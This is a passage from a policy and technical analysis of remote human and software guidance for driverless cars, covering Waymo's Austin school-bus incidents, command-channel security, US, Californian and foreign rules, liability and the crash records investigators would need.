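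Markey's office asked whether the assistant held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. Neither seems a likely explanation. The assistant was in Michigan, and by the office's own account only Waymo's overseas staff can work with just a local licence. The bus had its stop arms out both when the car stopped for it and when the car passed it, so even a picture several seconds old should have shown much the same thing.

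The assistant may have misread the video, misunderstood the question or answered too quickly. Four other vehicles had driven past the bus by then, which could have made it look as though the signals were off. These are guesses, and the board had not determined a probable cause as of September 2026. It has added to its investigation an incident in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026). Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028. He notes that the board's recommendations are not binding, and that the road safety regulator has often failed to respond to them satisfactorily.

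That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, has opened its own review of 2,895 Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix in November 2025. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

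The regulator wants to know whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The incident on 12 January suggests that at least some of them may have happened because a person told a waiting car to go. Better software for recognising buses can't prevent such a violation. Waymo would also have to change the question the assistants are asked, their training or how much weight the car gives their answers.

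### What a virtual supervisor would have changed

A virtual vehicle that received only the Waymo car's camera data and used the same recognition software would have been no better at telling whether the signals were active. It might even have behaved worse than the car if it had learned from human driving, as Liu and colleagues' virtual vehicles did at Changshu. The other five vehicles that passed the bus in Austin presumably had human drivers, so a program trained on that street's traffic that morning would have learned to pass the bus too.

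It is unclear how typical those drivers were. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, maintains that the company's cars are safer around school buses than people are. Koopman roughly estimates that the cars commit such violations perhaps ten times as often as people do. Either way, a virtual driver meant to supervise a car should follow the traffic law instead of copying local custom.

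An artificial world with other sources of information could have done much better. Koopman mentions that online tracking software shows where school buses are. With that data, the artificial world would have contained a school bus stopped at a pick-up point just before eight on a Monday morning. Suppose this raised the estimated chance of active signals from 90% to 99%. After the assistant's "no", the chance would still have been 67%, so the answer would probably have been wrong. The virtual vehicle could then have recommended that the car stay stopped and that a second assistant check the scene.

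The car was stationary, so there would have been plenty of time for this. The case is close to ideal for outside guidance because the decision was not urgent, the missing fact was available elsewhere, and waiting would have delayed the car by perhaps half a minute.

All of this could also have been done without virtual vehicles. A bus could transmit a short message whenever its stop arm is out. Or the car could follow a fixed rule during pick-up hours to stay behind a line near any stationary school bus until the bus moves off. The rule would hold whatever an assistant answered, unless two people agreed that the bus had broken down. Austin's school district had asked for a broader restriction, that Waymo stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Shepardson reports that Waymo refused.

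The artificial world would have a clearer advantage in situations no one has written a rule for. It could compare each answer from an assistant with everything else known about the street, and send conflicts to a second person. For that to work, it would need the power to hold the car back but not to send it forward. Otherwise a mistake in the artificial world could release a car that both the on-board software and the assistant would have kept still.

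### Forged, hijacked and outdated commands

The discussion so far has assumed an honest supervisor, but someone who broke into the channel could send their own commands, alter genuine ones or take over an assistant's account. In his letter to the companies, Markey warned that hostile actors might physically seize an overseas assistance centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles" (quoted in MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators*, 2026). An intruder would have less control than that over cars that accept only advice, but the Austin incident shows that false advice can still put a car where it shouldn't be.

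The standard protections are much the same as for online banking. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or changing messages in transit. With mutual authentication, the car and the control centre each prove their identity with a digital certificate before either accepts messages from the other. May Mobility said in its reply to Markey that it uses mutual authentication, constantly monitors communications and blocks expired commands. An expiry time prevents an intruder from recording a genuine "proceed" command and sending it again later. Aurora records every assistance session and links it to the identity of the person who opened it, which makes an attack easier to trace but doesn't stop it.

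None of this protects a car against a bad command from a legitimate source. The "No" from Michigan would have passed all of these checks. So would guidance from an artificial world that somebody had fed false sensor data, because the message would still carry a valid certificate. The main defence is each car's own checks, along with data from sources that a single intruder can't control.

The choice of rule also changes what an intruder can achieve. If the car must obey commands, a forged order to proceed could cause a crash. If the car may refuse, the intruder has to find a harmful command that passes the car's checks. If either side can impose a stop, a forged order to move is nearly useless, but a forged order to stop could halt a whole fleet at once, much as in Wuhan. The operator can reduce that risk by limiting how many cars one account can stop, requiring two people to approve stopping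 more than that, and having the cars pull over instead of stopping in their lanes.

Genuine commands can go out of date too. Waymo's November 2026 recall over manually controlled junctions followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions and something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An officer's wave is valid only until the officer signals something else, and a car that can't see the officer can't tell whether that has happened. Giving the command an expiry time doesn't fully solve this. If the permission lapses while the car is halfway across the junction, stopping may be worse than finishing the turn, and the car has to decide for itself which to do.

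## Who is answerable for remote guidance

When bad guidance contributes to a crash, the car's manufacturer, the remote assistant's employer, the company that runs the artificial world and the mobile network may each have reason to blame the others. In 2026, Senator Markey's office investigated remote guidance in the United States and put 14 questions to seven companies. None would disclose how often its staff intervene. Waymo was the only company with remote assistance staff overseas, and the only one where a large share of those staff had no American driving licence. No federal standard governs remote assistance, so each company apparently chose its own limit for acceptable delay.

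In a letter asking NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, to investigate, Markey (2026) concedes that remote operators "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He wants to regulate the practice rather than ban it, with rules on operators' licences, their location, the delay and what companies have to report.

### Licences and location

Markey's office argues that people who influence cars on American roads should know American traffic law, and that a driving licence is the usual proof. The only licence Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need is a Philippine one. McNamara replies that the assistants train on local road rules and must have a clean driving record and speak English at upper-intermediate level or better. Applicants also take tests of colour vision and spatial recognition, and every three months 45% of the assistants undergo a random drug and alcohol test.

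A licence is an imperfect test for this job because much of a driving test concerns handling a car, which an assistant never does. Motional exempts a few agents who can't get a licence because of a physical disability, which need not affect how well they judge whether cones close a lane. An exam on the traffic law of the city where the cars drive would test the relevant knowledge more directly. But Interiano explains that requiring a licence lets Aurora check applicants' driving records and exclude people with serious offences. The case for a licence is much stronger at Tesla, whose staff may have to drive.

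The arguments against overseas staff concern delay, security and law. Waymo's slower overseas connection matters little when a person advises a stopped car. The legal argument is stronger, because a centre abroad may be subject to foreign rules on data and cybersecurity, and American investigators would presumably find it harder to compel a witness there. Waymo also oversees these assistants through vendors, so another company might be answerable for a mistake.

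McNamara responds to security concerns by saying that Waymo encrypts its communications, bans personal devices from the operations floor and can move work between its four centres if one fails. Backup centres don't have to be abroad, since Zoox has several inside the United States for the same purpose.

### Why a count of interventions can mislead

The companies all withheld the number of requests their cars make for remote guidance, and their reasons for doing so are their best argument. McNamara writes that the raw number is "not material" to understanding how well Waymo's software performs, because its cars usually resolve the question before anyone answers. May Mobility adds that its own rate changes constantly as the technology improves, and that companies have no standard way to count, so comparisons could mislead.

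Suppose that in 1,000 miles, Company A's cars send 100 requests and resolve 90 of them before a person replies, while Company B's cars send 20 and wait for an answer every time. A's cars use human advice 10 times and B's use it 20 times, although the request counts make A look five times as dependent on people. Publishing these counts could even do harm if companies lowered them by making their cars guess instead of asking for help.

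This is a good objection to publishing only a count, but not to disclosure. Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan, which would have distinguished A from B. No company gave that figure either. A useful report would include the requests, the answers that arrived before the car had resolved the question, the answers the car rejected, and the answers that later proved wrong. The last two would also show how well the cars catch bad advice.

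Several companies called such details confidential. Waymo said that competitors could use them to learn about its engineering progress, and that it should not share them in a letter that might be published. Although there may be reason to keep the figures from competitors, a regulator could collect them in confidence and publish totals using common definitions.

The companies revealed little more about crashes. Markey asked them about every crash or near miss in which remote assistance had played a part. Motional said it had none. Waymo and May Mobility treated the details as confidential, and Tesla's letter did not address the question. Zoox replied that its public crash reports would mention any role remote guidance had played.

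### The bills in Congress

When the report came out on 31 March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would "soon" introduce a bill on remote operators' location and qualifications, latency and reporting. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December. His AV Safety Data Act, introduced two months before the report, is a separate bill that would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Those figures would have helped after the San Francisco power cut, but they would not show what the remote staff did.

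The federal rules on remote staff that have advanced furthest are for trucks, and form a small part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport funding bill. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) quotes the bill's requirement that all remote assistants, dispatchers of driverless trucks and remote drivers be physically in the United States or its territories. These workers would also need the qualifications and licence to operate a commercial vehicle, according to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*.

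Under the bill described in CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, the manufacturer would take on a human driver's duties while a Level 4 or 5 system is engaged in the conditions it was designed for. The manufacturer would keep those duties if the truck failed to detect that it had left those conditions or failed to reach a minimal risk condition. It would therefore be answerable if the truck followed a remote adviser's bad advice, without a long argument over whether the truck or the adviser was more at fault. The rule seems to leave a gap for remote driving, because the automated driving system may not be engaged while a person steers.

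The House transport committee passed the bill in May 2026 with only one opponent from each party, but it was still not law on 18 November (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Campaigners want the committee to abandon the bill after the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, has said there isn't time to start from scratch.

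Another bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would set national standards to keep driverless cars out of the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). By contrast, a draft House bill reported by Smart Cities Dive would stop states and cities from regulating any automated vehicle that has a safety case on file with NHTSA. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. If Congress passed that restriction, it could undo much of what California has done.

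### California's rules

California already requires more than the federal government. The state's vehicle code, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires manufacturers to continuously monitor the status of every driverless car on a public road. The person who answers the emergency phone line must have "situational awareness" of all these cars and be able to immobilise a car, let an emergency worker move it, or make it move as the worker directs. If officials send an electronic warning to avoid an area, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet away.

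Nobody can follow hundreds of cars individually, so in practice the person on the phone needs a live model of the fleet. California law therefore comes close to requiring a simple digital twin, although this twin would inform a person rather than guide the cars.

The governor signed another law, SB 1246, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. Its author, Senator Dave Cortese, wanted emergency workers to have "a direct line to someone who can act", according to his office's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*. An early version went much further, requiring remote assistants as well as remote drivers to hold California licences, with at least one such person for every three passenger vehicles, according to an analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 1246*. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246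 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that the bill imposed the same requirements on assistants and drivers even though their jobs differ greatly.

The official digest of the final law mentions no ratio. It applies the rule on location and licences only to remote drivers, so Waymo could apparently keep its assistants in the Philippines. But the law's preamble declares that people who provide "remote input" must be in the United States.

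Instead of meeting a fixed ratio of cars to assistants, manufacturers must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions they foresee, and enough staff to respond immediately. This seems a better rule. Waymo had roughly 43 cars per assistant, so a limit of three would have required about 14 times as many assistants, whether or not the cars needed them. The rule's weakness is that each manufacturer makes its own forecast, and one that had never considered a citywide power cut would plan for too few sessions.

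Manufacturers will also have to send the state quarterly data on stranded cars, response times and fleet-wide failures. City attorneys will be able to sue for civil penalties.

### Rules in other countries

The main legal systems divide responsibility quite differently.

| Rules | Who must supervise | Cars per person | Who answers for harm | What the company must record or report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
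| United States, federal | Nobody specified | No limit | Mostly a matter for state law | Certain crashes |
| California | A remote human operator whom emergency workers can reach within 30 seconds | No limit | The courts decide under general liability law | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision |
| United Kingdom | A licensed operator, once the full scheme starts | No limit in the Act | The insurer pays first; the authorised company answers for how the car drives | Whatever the authorisation and licence require |
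| Germany | A "technical supervisor", who must be a person | No fixed limit | The vehicle's keeper, regardless of fault, through compulsory insurance | Listed data, including outside commands and network delay |
| China | A remote safety operator for fully driverless taxis | Three | Depends partly on local rules | At least 90 seconds before a crash, including remote commands |
| UN vehicle regulations | Left to each country | Left to each country | Left to each country | Main events in the use of the automated system |

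Germany has dealt most directly with conflicts between a car and its supervisor. Under 2021 amendments to its Road Traffic Act, the technical supervisor can switch off a driverless vehicle or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and if the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must reject it and enter a minimal risk condition. This rule covers immediate danger, but it helps less when the question is what a situation means, as it was in Austin.

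Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the company that obtains authorisation for a vehicle is answerable for how it drives, while a licensed operator oversees journeys on which nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it. One company can hold both roles. The government has planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, so at the end of 2026 much of it is not yet in force. An Act of 2018 already provides for insurers to compensate people injured by self-driving vehicles and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

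China's limit of three comes from trial guidelines that its transport ministry issued in December 2023. The guidelines let fully driverless taxis operate with remote safety operators if the city government agrees. Cities have added their own rules. In Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays for harm when the car is at fault, and can then claim from the manufacturer if a defect caused the harm.

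The UN regulations cover the approval of vehicle designs, so they contain little about staffing or compensation. Regulation 157, for Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, requires a recorder that stores events such as when the system was on and when it signalled the driver to take over. A UN working party agreed on a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving systems in January 2026, but it could not take effect before 2027.

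### The legal status of a virtual supervisor

Suppose the artificial world sends a car an instruction to pass a parked van at 30 km/h, no person sees the instruction before it goes out, and the car hits a child. The drafters of these rules had a human supervisor in mind, so none of the rules clearly applies to the virtual vehicle.

Software that guides vehicles is almost certainly not a remote operator. Germany's technical supervisor has to be a natural person, and the operator on California's emergency line has to be human. The June version of SB 1246 likewise defined remote assistance in terms of "a natural person", according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026). A company can't replace such a person with software and still comply. Rules about the licence and location of operators don't apply to software, so a company that replaced an assistant abroad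 with a server abroad would avoid a rule on where assistants work, although the worries about delay and foreign law would be the same.

Whether the virtual vehicle is part of the automated driving system depends on how the car uses the messages it receives from the virtual vehicle. If the server steers, it performs part of the driving task and could count as part of the system under SAE International's definition. Under British law, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it, so a court might have to decide whether a distant data centre counts as the vehicle's equipment. Germany requires a vehicle to be able to perform the driving task by itself within its approved area, which probably rules out a car that depends on a server to steer.

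If the car can refuse the guidance, the virtual vehicle looks more like a live map or a traffic report. German law would still treat its messages as information from outside, which the vehicle must store. In China, a recorder would clearly have to store a remote command to brake, but it is less clear whether a recommended speed counts as a command.

The classification matters much more to the child's family when a city or a mapping company runs the artificial world than when one manufacturer runs both that world and the car. With a separate supplier, the manufacturer can argue that the guidance was wrong, while the supplier argues that the car should have checked it. Britain's insurance rule suggests a fair solution, in which one party compensates the family promptly and then recovers a share from the others. If that party is the manufacturer or its insurer, the manufacturer also has a strong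 reason to make the car check the guidance it receives.

A regulator could approve the virtual vehicle and the on-board system together and make one company answerable for both, even if engineers treat them as separate. An update to the artificial world would then need the same testing as an update to the car, since either could change how thousands of vehicles drive.

### Records that would separate the errors

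An investigator needs more than a recording of the crash. The car, the twin, the network and the operator each leave different evidence.

| Possible source of the error | Records an investigator would need |
|---|---|
| The car | Raw sensor data, the objects its software detected, its plan before the guidance arrived, and whether and why it accepted the guidance |
| The twin | Every input with its time, the simulated scene, the software version and the options it compared |
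| The network | When each message left and arrived, when it expired and which messages were lost |
| The operator | The question, the picture on the screen, the answer and how long it took |

Suppose the twin's message was correct when it left the server at 8:00:00.0, because nobody was near the van, and was valid for half a second. A child stepped out at 8:00:00.8, and the car received the message at 8:00:01.2 and followed it. The network was slow, but the car also acted on a message that had expired 0.7 seconds earlier. If the record shows only that the car received an instruction and followed it, the twin appears to be at fault, even though its message was correct when sent.

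The clocks also have to agree. If the car's clock runs 0.8 seconds slow, its log will show the message arriving at 8:00:00.4, just before it expired, and both the network and the car will appear to have worked properly. The systems should therefore synchronise their clocks regularly and record the remaining error.

The recording may also not go back far enough. Suppose an assistant approves a path, and the car waits 40 seconds for cyclists to pass, then hits one. A recorder that kept only the last 30 seconds would lose the assistant's approval. China's 90 seconds would include it, but not an approval given two minutes before the collision. It would be better to keep everything from when the car requests help or the twin first recommends the manoeuvre.

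The American companies already record much of what their remote staff do. Tesla logs all remote actions, and Zoox records everything its remote staff enter. May Mobility writes each agent's proposals into the vehicle's log and records the agents' screens, but after the session it does not keep the raw data it streamed to them. The screen recording should usually show what the agent saw. But if the picture was blurred or late, the raw data might have shown whether the camera, the network or the display caused the problem.

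The twin is harder to investigate because it keeps changing. Investigators would want to run it again with the child in the scene. If it then recommended 20 km/h, the missing data caused the bad advice. If it still recommended 30, the fault was probably in its predictions or its choice of action. This test requires the exact version that was running, so a twin that recalibrates every few minutes has to save each version that sends guidance to a car. The data Germany requires would include the message and the network delay, but not the simulation that produced the message.

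All of these records may belong to a company that could lose money because of them. To address this, the company could send the regulator a digital fingerprint of each log soon after a crash. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the file, and computing it again would give a different code if anyone had altered the file. It reveals nothing about how the software works, so the company could prove that the log is the original while protecting its trade secrets.
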